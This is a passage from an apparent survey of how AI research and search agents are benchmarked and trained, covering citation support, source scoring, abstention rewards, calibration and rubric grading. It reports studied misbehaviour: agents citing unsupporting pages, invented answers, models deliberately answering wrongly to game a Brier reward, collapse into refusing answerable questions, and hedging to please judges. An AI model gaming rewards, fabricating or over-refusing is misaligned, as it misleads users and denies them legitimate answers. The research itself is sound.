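*LaunderBench* uses invented pages, so it can't show how often agents cite copies in practice. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. Of 256 answers that had already passed an automatic check of the final answer, 85 (33.2 percent) cited several pages that all traced back to the same evidence. Another 23 had no valid citation. An outcome reward would have given all of these answers full marks.

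The *DeepTRACE* audit framework (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) breaks an answer into statements. For each statement, it records which sources the agent cites and, separately, which sources support it. Comparing the two records exposes citations that look convincing but don't support the text.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ICBCBench*, a benchmark for financial research, measured how often cited pages supported the text in reports from three research products. The figures are averages across 20 tasks in each language:

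| Product | English reports | Chinese reports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 deep research | 74.5% | 79.4% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 56.9% | 73.2% |
| Jina DeepSearch | 46.4% | 38.0% |

The measure counts a citation as unsupported if the grader could not open the page, so some failures may be broken links or blocked pages rather than misreported sources. Even so, a reader could not rely on about a quarter of the best product's English citations, because the page either did not support the claim or could not be opened.

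Auditing one report may not show which sources an agent will cite in the next. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) describes giving a commercial agent the same prompt ten times. The median overlap between the citations of two reports, measured as shared links divided by all distinct links, was just over 0.01. For two reports with 50 links each, that would mean about one link in common. The overlap was higher for the organizations and other subjects mentioned, with a median of about 0.12. A tester should therefore run each prompt several times before judging an agent's choice of sources.

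### What poor sources cost in a benchmark

*ICBCBench* also includes a score for source quality. It sorts web addresses into four levels of authority, with official institutions and leading financial outlets at the top, and gives each level a value between 0 and 1. It then reduces the value according to the page's age:

source score = 100 × average of (authority × e^(−0.002 × age in days))

The final mark for a report is

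0.8 × expert criteria + 0.1 × citation support + 0.1 × source score

where each part runs from 0 to 100. A model judge scores the expert criteria using a list that financial experts wrote for each task.

An agent with the worst possible sources would score 10 points lower than one with perfect sources. In practice, the loss is much smaller because no product came close to a perfect source score. On the English tasks, OpenAI's agent had a source score of 15.5, which added about 1.5 points to its mark of 71.8. With worthless sources and the same other scores, it would still have received 70.3. A two-point increase in its expert score would have made up the difference.

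The full benchmark averages the report mark with a score on short-answer questions, which halves the direct penalty for poor sources again, to only about 0.8 points. Poor sources could also lower the expert score if they led to errors that the judge noticed.

In an even clearer example from the published results, DeerFlow with GPT-5.5 has no recorded citation or source scores, and its 64.85 on the English tasks equals 0.8 times its expert score. So it got no points for citations or sources, but it still finished slightly ahead of Gemini Deep Research, which got 64.77 with points for both.

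Averaging across sources also gives no extra weight to the ones that matter most. If a report cites 20 pages and its main conclusion rests on one unreliable page, replacing that page with a perfect source would add at most half a point to the mark.

The age adjustment explains some of the low source scores. An official document keeps 48 percent of its value after one year, 23 percent after two and less than 3 percent after five. This makes sense for a share price, but not for the text of a law still in force. The lighthouse authority's register from 1871 would be worth almost nothing, even though it is the best source for the date.

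### Prestige and accuracy

A more basic objection to rating web addresses is that it rewards prestige rather than accuracy. A newspaper that repeats the date in the visitors' guide would outrank a hobbyist's website that has a photograph of the register. Such ratings may also discourage an agent from reporting a well-supported minority view when the best-known outlets all repeat the standard one. Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that contrarian market insights are hard to grade automatically.

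MisKnow-Agent found that the agents it tested were more likely to believe false documents attributed to impressive publishers. A training reward for citing such publishers could strengthen that tendency.

Rating sources by web address is still useful because it takes little work, gives consistent results, and an agent can't improve the ratings by writing more persuasively. If you know nothing else about two pages, the publisher's record is a reasonable place to start comparing them.

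But the reliability of a source depends on the claim. A company's website is a good source for the price of its product but a poor one for its safety. A forum post may be the best evidence of what users complain about, but weak evidence of what caused the problem. A better score would therefore rate each source together with the claim it supports, and take into account whether the publisher could know the fact first-hand.

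It also matters whether several sources are independent. *AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a system that gives less weight to sources that share authors or institutions, or that are closely linked by citations. This would catch some copying, but it could also penalize separate experiments in a small field where researchers all tend to cite one another.

Some claims need only one source. Zhao and colleagues grade answers from 1 to 7 and cap an honest answer at 3 if all the available evidence comes from one origin. This is too strict for the lighthouse, where the register alone is better evidence than any number of guidebooks. Jiao and colleagues found a similar gap in their labels, which had no category for one good source that other pages repeat. They added the number of independent sources to the record they pass between models.

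To find out whether an agent relies on prestige, a tester can vary the publisher and the truth of the claim separately:

| Publisher | Page with the true date, 1871 | Page with the false date, 1869 |
|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | An article based on the register | An article that repeats the visitors' guide |
| Hobbyist's website | A photograph of the register | A list of dates with no sources |

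The tester shows the agent one page at a time and asks whether that page establishes the date. An agent that trusts newspapers and distrusts hobbyists will be right about two of the four pages, as will an agent that accepts or rejects every page. To get all four right, an agent has to check the source of each page's date.

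## How to test and reward honest reporting of uncertainty

Even an agent that judges its sources well will face questions the evidence doesn't settle. Suppose the lighthouse authority's register is lost, and the only date the agent can find is the unsourced 1869 in the visitors' guide. A careful researcher would call the date uncertain or decline to give one. Whether a trained agent does the same depends partly on how heavily its training penalizes wrong answers.

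### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ (lambda). If the agent's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving that answer earns, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = p(1 + λ) − λ

Answering beats abstention when this is above zero, which happens when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The table shows this threshold for four values of λ, and the average reward for a guess that has a 20 percent chance of being right:

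| Cost of a wrong answer (λ) | Answering pays above this chance of being right | Average reward for a 20% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.20 |
| 0.1 | 9% | +0.12 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.20 |

Exact match and BrowseComp's yes-or-no grading both set λ to 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that accuracy tests reward unwarranted guessing in this way, and that this helps explain why even the best models still confidently state falsehoods. They also trace part of the problem to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word.

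A tester can correct for this without writing new questions by recording right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Anyone can then calculate the score for their own λ. In the earlier example, one checkpoint got 60 questions right and abstained on 40, while the other got 62 right and 38 wrong. The second scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 2/38, or about 5 percent, of the credit for a right one. Few people who rely on research would set the penalty that low.

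### Taking the evidence away

Testing whether an agent abstains when it should requires questions that the agent can't answer from its sources. Yang and colleagues made some by deleting evidence from the collection they used in their echo experiments. For each question, they found and hid the passage that states the answer, along with related passages that also revealed it. They repeated this for up to four rounds, stopping when the search found no more such passages, and dropped any question whose answer was still revealed. The agent should abstain on the remaining questions, and the prompt allowed it to.

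Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 47 percent of these questions. After 100 steps of exact-match training, it abstained on 3 to 14 percent, depending on the run. A smaller Qwen model's abstention rate fell from 36 to 5 percent. Llama-3.1-8B rarely abstained even before training, and its rate fell from 5 to 3 percent.

One deleted passage gave the childhood nickname that the American football player Colin Kaepernick preferred. The agent trained on exact match made up a plausible nickname. The agent trained with EchoSpec ran three different searches, found no passage that supported an answer, and abstained.

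The untrained model wasn't very good at choosing when to abstain, so the fall from 47 percent was a smaller loss of skill than it looks. All the models in this part of the study abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was there. Much of the caution that training removed was therefore indiscriminate. As with planted claims, a tester should also run the same questions with the evidence in place.

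The prompt also affects how often an agent abstains. Search-R1 abstained on 0.2 percent of the deleted-evidence questions when given its own instructions, which don't mention abstention. With a prompt that permitted abstention, it abstained on 36.6 percent of them, but also on 30.2 percent of the questions whose evidence was intact. The prompt made it abstain more often without making it much better at telling when it should.

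### The hallucination tax

The same thing happens in mathematics, without any search. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, took competition problems and had a model make them unanswerable, for example by removing a key fact. In one problem, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one. The solver is given the average of the rest and has to find the erased number. If "starting with 1" is removed, many answers are possible. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered "37."

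After this training, four models refused between 0 and 16 percent of the questions in three unanswerable sets, even though each prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those. The table compares the two kinds of training on unanswerable problems and on AMC, a set of 40 answerable competition problems:

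| Model | Refusals, usual training | Refusals, with 10% unanswerable | AMC accuracy, usual training | AMC accuracy, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 55% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 57% | 47% |

The three larger models learned to refuse, while the smallest barely changed. Accuracy fell most on AMC, and by no more than 5 points on the other four answerable sets.

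The training also seemed to affect how the first model handled factual questions. Its refusals rose from 9 to 99 percent on unanswerable ones, such as where all aliens are located. But all the sets of answerable questions were mathematical, so the study doesn't show how often this model would refuse a factual question that it could answer. A manual check of 300 altered problems from the training data also found that about 13 percent were not proper unanswerable questions.

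### Paying an agent to refuse

Search agents turned out to be harder to fix. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, mixed unanswerable questions into the training of a 7-billion-parameter search agent. They tried this both from scratch and after a round of imitation learning from a stronger model. These are the results on three ordinary sets of questions, in percent:

| Share of unanswerable training questions | From scratch: refused | From scratch: correct | After imitation: refused | After imitation: correct |
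|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 47.2 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 48.3 | 0.1 | 54.5 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 42.5 | 0.4 | 55.1 |
| 30% | 52.2 | 30.5 | 1.8 | 55.7 |

When trained from scratch, the agent went from refusing almost no questions to refusing half of them. The same data had almost no effect on an agent that had first been trained by imitation. A likely reason is that this agent rarely refused at the start, so the training had few refusals to reinforce.

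A more obvious fix is to give every refusal a small reward, while a wrong answer still earns zero. If a refusal earns r, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds r. With r at 0.05, an agent should refuse only when that chance is below 5 percent. When Zhang and colleagues trained an agent from scratch with this reward, it refused 99.9 percent of the questions and got none right. Without the reward for refusing, the agent learned to answer 49 percent correctly.

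Their own method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), sets a different reward for each question. They first measure how often an ordinary search agent answers the question correctly. If this success rate is p, the basic reward for refusing is

r = 1 − p^γ

where γ (gamma) is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1, and p counts as at least 0.05. The best results came with γ at 0.2:

| Earlier success rate on the question | Basic reward for refusing |
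|---|---|
| 5% or less | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 25% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.02 |

Refusing therefore earns a high reward on questions that the agent is likely to get wrong and almost none on easy ones. If the agent's chances haven't changed since they were measured, answering and refusing earn about the same reward on average at a success rate of 25 percent. The reward for refusing also depends on how often the agent refuses across the whole batch of attempts. It can drop as low as −1 when the agent refuses more often than expected, and it rises when the agent refuses too rarely.

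The next table shows results after imitation learning. Precision here means the share of the answers given that are right.

| Reward for refusing | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| AWA-RL | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

Compared with training that gave no reward for refusing, AWA-RL produced about 23 fewer right answers and about 157 fewer wrong ones per 1,000 questions. By the formula above, this is an improvement if a wrong answer does more than about 15 percent as much harm as a right answer does good. The fixed reward prevented about as many wrong answers but lost nearly three times as many right ones. It didn't cause a collapse here, so a fixed reward can work if the agent can already search.

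AWA-RL's refusals did not carry over to another set-up. Yang and colleagues ran the released agent on one half of their deleted-evidence test, and it never explicitly refused to answer. It gave a wrong answer 27 percent of the time, and in another 60 percent of cases it asked for a fifth search when the limit was four. Some of those attempts might have ended in a refusal if the agent had been allowed more searches. But it also refused only about 1 percent or less of ordinary questions, compared with 19 percent in Zhang and colleagues' own tests.

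### Why a tiny reward had such a large effect

The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain the collapse at 0.05. Yang and colleagues show that dividing by the group's standard deviation can remove λ from the calculation.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a question, and all of them fail. Two end in abstention and earn 0, while six end in wrong answers and earn −λ. Then

mean = −6λ/8 = −0.75λ

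standard deviation = λ × √(2 × 6) / 8 = 0.433λ

advantage of an abstention = (0 + 0.75λ) / 0.433λ = +1.73

advantage of a wrong answer = (−λ + 0.75λ) / 0.433λ = −0.58

λ appears above and below the line and cancels. The table compares the advantages with and without the division:

| λ | Abstention, with division | Wrong answer, with division | Abstention, without | Wrong answer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
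| 0.1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.075 | −0.025 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +2.25 | −0.75 |

This group produces the same update whether the designer sets λ to 0.1, to discourage only the wildest guesses, or to 3. The advantage of +1.73 equals that of a correct answer in the earlier lighthouse example, where two of eight attempts were right. GRPO therefore reinforces abstention in a group with no correct answers as strongly as it reinforced the two correct answers in that example.

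A small reward for refusing has the same effect as a small penalty for being wrong. Under GRPO, if seven attempts are wrong and the eighth is a refusal that earns 0.05, the refusal has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. An agent that is still learning to search fails in most groups, so refusals get this boost repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues trained with GRPO, so this probably contributed to the 99.9 percent refusal rate.

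The sizes of the rewards still have some effect on the advantages when a group contains all three outcomes. With one correct answer, one refusal worth 0.05 and six wrong answers, the advantages are +2.64, −0.25 and −0.40. But He, He and colleagues (2026), who independently found the same cancellation, report in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that such groups are rare. Most groups in their training runs contained only one or two different rewards.

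EchoSpec fixes this by subtracting the mean without doing the division. With the division and λ at 0.1, agents abstained on 61 to 79 percent of answerable questions within 50 steps. Without it, abstention could be gradually adjusted through λ. As Yang and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 0.2, abstention on questions whose evidence had been deleted rose from 31 to 45 percent, and accuracy on the original collection fell from 24.7 to 20.9 percent. Abstention was already at 31 percent when λ was 0 because a quarter of the altered training collections had the evidence deleted, and the reward gave a full point for abstaining on those.

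Under EchoSpec's full reward, a correct answer without the supporting passage earns only 0.25. With λ at 0.1, this raises the confidence an agent needs before answering without the passage from 9 percent to 0.1/(0.25 + 0.1), or about 29 percent.

The table shows how often agents abstained when Yang and colleagues deleted the evidence and when they left it in place:

| Agent | Evidence deleted | Evidence intact | Difference (points) |
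|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, with a prompt that permits abstention | 36.6% | 30.2% | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after EchoSpec | 37.6% | 27.8% | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after EchoSpec | 52.5% | 25.0% | 27.5 |

The Llama result is a clear improvement, but it comes from a single run. The Qwen agent is only slightly better than Search-R1 at telling the two cases apart, and it abstains less often on deleted evidence than the untrained model did (49.2 percent in the main comparison). EchoSpec restored much of the abstention that exact-match training removes, but it did little more for Qwen.

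On seven ordinary question sets, the questions the Llama agent refused were mostly hard. It refused about a third of the questions, and a version trained on exact match got only 19.6 percent of the refused ones right. The exact-match version got 51.6 percent right on the questions the EchoSpec agent chose to answer.

### Letting the user set the threshold

A fixed λ trains the agent to use one confidence threshold, but a journalist checking a date before publication and a student looking for a first lead would want different ones. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the required confidence in the prompt, and He and colleagues trained models to follow that instruction. If the required confidence is p, the penalty λ for a wrong answer is p/(1 − p), so a requirement of 75 percent corresponds to λ = 3.

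An earlier attempt by another group had failed because the model behaved the same whatever the target. Its developers blamed the difficulty of training on many targets at once. He and his colleagues reproduced the failure, then got the model to respond to the target by removing the division by the standard deviation. The penalty also grows without bound as the target approaches 100 percent, so they limited it by scaling down all the rewards for high targets together, which leaves the threshold unchanged.

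As the target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still short of the 90 percent target.

It did much worse on the obscure facts in SimpleQA Verified, where even the 30-billion-parameter model missed its targets by 37 points on average. These models had no search tools and could answer only 8 percent of the questions correctly when they were required to answer. A search agent would have more information, but it would also have to judge whether its sources were good enough, which this study didn't test.

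### When abstention takes over

Removing the division doesn't always make a penalty safe. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, used an update method without the division to train a small model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, with a penalty for errors. For 500 easy questions, the model's median probability of choosing to answer fell from 1.000 to less than 0.01 within ten steps. When Che and colleagues made it answer, it still got 94 to 97 percent of these questions right.

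The model stopped answering easy questions because of its training on hard ones. Refusing the hard questions was the better choice, but the model's tendency to refuse wasn't specific to each question, so the updates affected the easy ones too. When Che and colleagues removed the reward for the hard questions and changed nothing else, the model kept answering the easy ones.

Once a model refuses nearly everything, it has trouble recovering, because it rarely produces an answer that could earn a reward. Developers usually add a term to the training objective that pulls a model back toward its original behavior, but its effect also fades as the refusal rate approaches 100 percent. A larger model recovered in one run, after more than 6,000 steps.

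A developer could easily miss the problem because the average reward rises from negative to zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress on the training curve. A drop in the answer rate on questions the model is known to get right is a better warning sign.

Che and colleagues show that this collapse requires a penalty so large that answering every question would lose points on average. That condition is easy to meet with hard browsing questions. If an agent gets 10 percent of its training questions right, any λ above 0.11 meets it. EchoSpec's models got more than 20 percent right with λ at 0.1, which may be why they avoided the collapse.

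To prevent the collapse, Che and colleagues suggest taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports how confident it is. After training, the developer hides any answer whose confidence is below the chosen threshold. An answer with 60 percent confidence would reach a user for whom λ is 1 but not one for whom it is 3. The developer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

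### Rewarding a stated confidence

This approach requires an agent to be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. For example, about 70 percent of the answers that such an agent gives with 70 percent confidence are correct.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by their stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose an agent gives 50 answers with 90 percent confidence and 50 with 60 percent, and gets 30 right in each group. The first group has a gap of 30 points and the second has none, so the error is 15 points.

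If the same agent said "60 percent" every time, its error would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In both versions of the example, AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train calibration with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. If q is the confidence, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

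reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |

Suppose an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. Reporting "60 percent" earns 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36 on average, while reporting either "30 percent" or "90 percent" earns 0.27. In general, the agent maximizes its average reward by reporting the true probability p, which earns p². Since p² rises with p, the agent also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

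Damani and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs supplied. A third of the questions lacked one of the two necessary paragraphs, and another third lacked both. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only for correctness got 63.0 percent right, with a calibration error of 37 points and an AUROC of 0.50. With the Brier score added to the reward, it got 62.1 percent right, with a calibration error of 3 points and an AUROC of 0.69.

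On six other sets of questions, its error averaged 21 points, compared with 46 for ordinary training and 40 for the untrained model. Calibration on unfamiliar questions was therefore much better, but still far from reliable.

### Deliberate wrong answers

If the Brier score has too much weight in the reward, an agent can do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer than by trying. With weight w, an agent that has probability p of being correct and reports it honestly earns p − w × p(1 − p) on average. When w is 2 and p is 0.3, this is −0.12, whereas an answer that is certain to be wrong, reported with zero confidence, earns 0.

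This happens in practice, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions with some sources removed:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
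| Correctness and Brier score, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a weight of 2, accuracy fell by more than half on hard questions but by only about a sixth on easy ones. The model had begun to give up on questions it predicted it would get wrong. Some of the models trained on such rewards replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, so abstention returned even though no rule provided for it.

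### How well search agents know when they are wrong

Search can also make a model more confident in its wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared one 3-billion-parameter model in three conditions: without tools, with a prompt to use tools, and after reinforcement learning with tools. On HotpotQA questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions, its average confidence in its answers was 86 percent without search, 91 percent with a prompt to search, and 97 percent after training.

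The opposite happened when the tool ran code that the model wrote to solve mathematics problems. On one set of competition problems, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 97 to 87 percent. Xuan and colleagues suggest that code often fails with a visible error message, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, so the agent treats having searched as a reason to be confident.

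They also tested several training rewards on search agents. They were concerned that, under the Brier reward with a weight of 1, an agent that states zero confidence earns 0 whether its answer is right or wrong. The average reward is p², where p is the chance of success, so a weak agent also gains little by improving. Raising p from 5 to 10 percent adds only 0.0075, compared with 0.05 when only correctness is rewarded.

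Their alternative gives every right answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0, and adjusts the amounts within each range according to the stated confidence. If the two adjustments have equal weight, honest confidence is still the best policy. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter agent, which had not trained on SimpleQA Verified:

| Training reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error (points) | SimpleQA Verified: accuracy | SimpleQA Verified: calibration error (points) |
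|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.8% | 42.4 | 40.7% | 44.1 |
| With Brier score, weight 1 | 48.7% | 33.0 | 24.4% | 5.0 |
| With Brier score, weight 1/3 | 52.8% | 36.8 | 40.5% | 17.7 |
| With separate ranges for right and wrong | 56.8% | 32.6 | 40.9% | 15.0 |

The Brier score with a weight of 1 produced the best calibration on SimpleQA Verified but lowered the agent's accuracy by 16 points. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, by contrast, saw little or no loss of accuracy with the same weight. On this evidence, the reward with separate ranges is the safer choice for a search agent because it improved calibration without lowering accuracy. It also made confidence somewhat better at separating right from wrong answers, with AUROC rising from 0.55 to 0.64 on HotpotQA and from 0.78 to 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified.

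An error of about 33 points on HotpotQA is still large. If the agent was overconfident throughout, it claimed about 89 percent confidence but was right 57 percent of the time. Damani and colleagues reached an error of 3 points on their version of HotpotQA, where two-thirds of the training examples lacked some of the evidence. The search agents may have needed such examples, though the two studies differ in other ways.

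All of these search agents had 3 to 7 billion parameters, and Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how the problem changes with scale. A buyer therefore can't assume that a leading browsing agent's calibration error is the same or smaller. BrowseComp already collects confidence figures, so a developer that publishes an accuracy score could also publish the calibration error from the same run.

### A confidence for each claim

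A choice between answering and abstaining suits a question with one short answer. A research report makes many claims, and the evidence for them varies. A report on the lighthouse might rest on evidence like this:

| Claim | Evidence | How sure the report should sound |
|---|---|---|
| Keepers first lit the lamp in 1871 | The authority's register | Almost certain |
| Builders finished the tower in 1869 | The agent's explanation for the guide's date | Plausible |
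| The magazine took its name from the lighthouse | A former editor's memoir | Likely |
| The engineer designed no other lighthouse | A search that found none | Uncertain |

If the agent abstained because of the last claim, the reader would lose the first claim. If it gave the whole report a confidence of 70 percent, the reader couldn't tell which claims to check.

Tan and colleagues describe one method that comes closer to what a report needs. The model attaches a confidence to each sentence, and the reward depends on how well that confidence matches a judge's verdict on whether the sentence is correct. But the reward covers only calibration, so it gives the model no separate reason to make its sentences true or useful.

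Adding a reward for correctness to every claim would create a different problem, because the agent could raise its score by choosing which claims to include. Suppose a claim with probability p of being correct earns p² on average, as in the reward that Damani and colleagues use. Ten trivial claims, each 99 percent certain, would earn 9.8 points in total, while the claim that answers the user's question might be 60 percent certain and earn 0.36. The agent would gain by padding the report if the reward is a total, or by leaving out the hard claim if it is an average. A designer would have to weight the claims by how much they matter to the question.

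Claims in a report also depend on one another. If the agent has identified the wrong lighthouse, most of the claims in the table are wrong, however good the evidence for each one looks. The agent would need to report how sure it is of the identification, and how sure it is of each fact if the identification is right.

The grader is another source of error. If a model judge gives credit to vague or hedged sentences, the agent can raise its reward by hedging. Che and colleagues limit their conclusions to answers that a program can grade, partly for this reason.

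Finally, a percentage doesn't show where the doubt comes from. An agent might report 40 percent confidence because it found one weak source, or because it found two good ones that disagree. The reader should look for more sources in the first case, and work out why the two differ in the second.

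## How to grade a long research report

Two good research reports on the same subject may have few claims in common, so a grader can't match a report against one reference answer. Most report benchmarks instead use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria usually written for one question. A model judge reads the report and decides which criteria it meets. The benchmark's designers first have to choose the questions, decide who writes the criteria, settle on a standard of comparison and find a way to check citations.

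### Where the questions come from

To build *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 96,147 queries that users had typed into a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out 44,019 that called for several rounds of searching and a report, and sorted them by subject. Experienced specialists then wrote 100 new tasks with roughly the same mix of subjects, half in English and half in Chinese.

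The 101 prompts in *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are based on ideas from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions. One is about whether social media has done society more good or more harm. ScholarQA-CS2, described in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), has 100 computer science test questions from real users.

Other designers work backwards from a text to a task, much as BrowseComp's trainers worked backwards from an answer to a question. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) has 132 tasks drawn from articles by experts, and the agent may not use the article its task is based on. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has 144 tasks generated from networks of related Wikipedia topics.

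A designer who starts from an existing text has a ready list of things to check. But it also means somebody has already answered the question, which may not be true of the questions people most need help with.

### Who writes the criteria

People wrote all 2,593 criteria in ResearchRubrics, about 26 per prompt. One person drafted each prompt and its criteria, a second returned them for revision until they were good enough, and a third made final changes. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts because they were skilled at designing tasks. The experts chose subjects they knew but were not necessarily specialists in them. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of work, or over an hour per criterion.

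In DeepResearch Bench, the model judge writes the criteria for each task. This is much cheaper, but Sharma and colleagues object that it is circular, because models set the standard for other models.

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* that criteria a model writes from memory also tend to be superficial. These criteria often check whether a report is clear and coherent but miss the specialist knowledge that determines whether it is correct. Mei and colleagues therefore have a model research the question before it writes any criteria, so that the criteria can cover common mistakes.

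In DeepResearch Bench II, a model extracts grading criteria from the expert article, and people then revise them. Meituan, a Chinese company with a competing agent, reports in its *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) that the expert review took more than 400 hours for 9,430 criteria, or about two and a half minutes each.

Mind2Web 2, a 2025 benchmark, arranges its criteria in a tree, dividing broad requirements into smaller ones that a judge can check one at a time. Sharma and colleagues report that its tasks have an average of 50 model-generated criteria each. They also note that the tasks are narrower than open research questions so that the automatic judge can handle them. Synthesis in these tasks is therefore probably closer to assembling the required items than to forming a view of them.

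A tree suits research in which one finding depends on another. For the lighthouse, "identifies the right lighthouse" could be a branch, with the engineer, magazine and lighting date below it. A designer could then withhold credit for those three details if the agent described the wrong lighthouse. With a flat list, the agent might still get credit for a date that happens to match.

### Turning the verdicts into a score

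ResearchRubrics gives each criterion a weight from −5 to 5. A negative weight marks a fault, so a report that meets the criterion loses points. The judge returns 1 if the report meets a criterion, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it does not. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and mᵢ is the verdict, then

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ)

The denominator is the highest total that a report can reach. Suppose an agent writes a short history of the lighthouse, and the rubric has four criteria:

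| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1871 as the year keepers first lit the lamp | +5 | Met | +5 |
| Describes the bridge that the engineer lost to a flood | +3 | Partly met | +1.5 |
| Explains why the visitors' guide gives 1869 | +2 | Not met | 0 |
| Makes claims about the magazine without citing a source | −4 | Partly met | −2 |

The points add up to 4.5 and the positive weights to 10, so the score is 45 percent.

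Sharma and colleagues also report scores without partial credit, where "partly met" counts as "not met." The lighthouse report would then get 5 out of 10, or 50 percent. It loses the half credit for the bridge, but it is no longer penalized for the uncited claims. Stricter grading can raise a score when a rubric includes items that penalize faults.

### Scoring a report alone or against another

The lighthouse report got its 45 percent without being compared to other reports. When Du and colleagues tried scoring reports one at a time, the judge gave nearly all of them high marks, so they have it score each report alongside a reference report on the same task.

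The judge grades both reports on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It first decides how much each of these should count for the task, averaging several attempts, and then writes weighted criteria under each heading. Every report ends up with a single number, and the published score is the ratio

score = report / (report + reference)

If a report gets 0.72 and the reference gets 0.80, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.80) = 0.47, usually written as 47. A report exactly as good as the reference gets 50.

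This formula compresses the scores. With the reference at 0.80, a perfect report would get only 1 / 1.80, or about 56. Improving a report from 0.72 to 0.80 adds less than three points. A gap on this benchmark can therefore mean a larger difference in quality than the same gap on a rubric scored from 0 to 100.

Google's Gemini Deep Research wrote the reference reports in April 2025. In the original tests, the same product scored 48.9, close to the 50 you would expect from an agent compared with itself. The reference reports may contain mistakes and are not an answer key.

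*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with one another on 40 tasks taken from DeepResearch Bench, its successor and ResearchRubrics. The judge scores each report alone on whether it does what the task requires. For reasoning and synthesis, the judge compares reports in pairs, seeing each pair twice with the order reversed. A statistical model then converts these preferences into a score from 0 to 100. A synthesis score of 79 means that an agent usually did better than the others in the test, not that it achieved 79 percent of what an ideal report would contain.

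### Checking the citations

Suppose the lighthouse report makes ten claims, six with one citation each and four with none. The judge opens the six cited pages and finds that five support their claims.

citation precision = supporting citations / all citations = 5/6 = 83%

citation recall = supported claims / all claims = 5/10 = 50%

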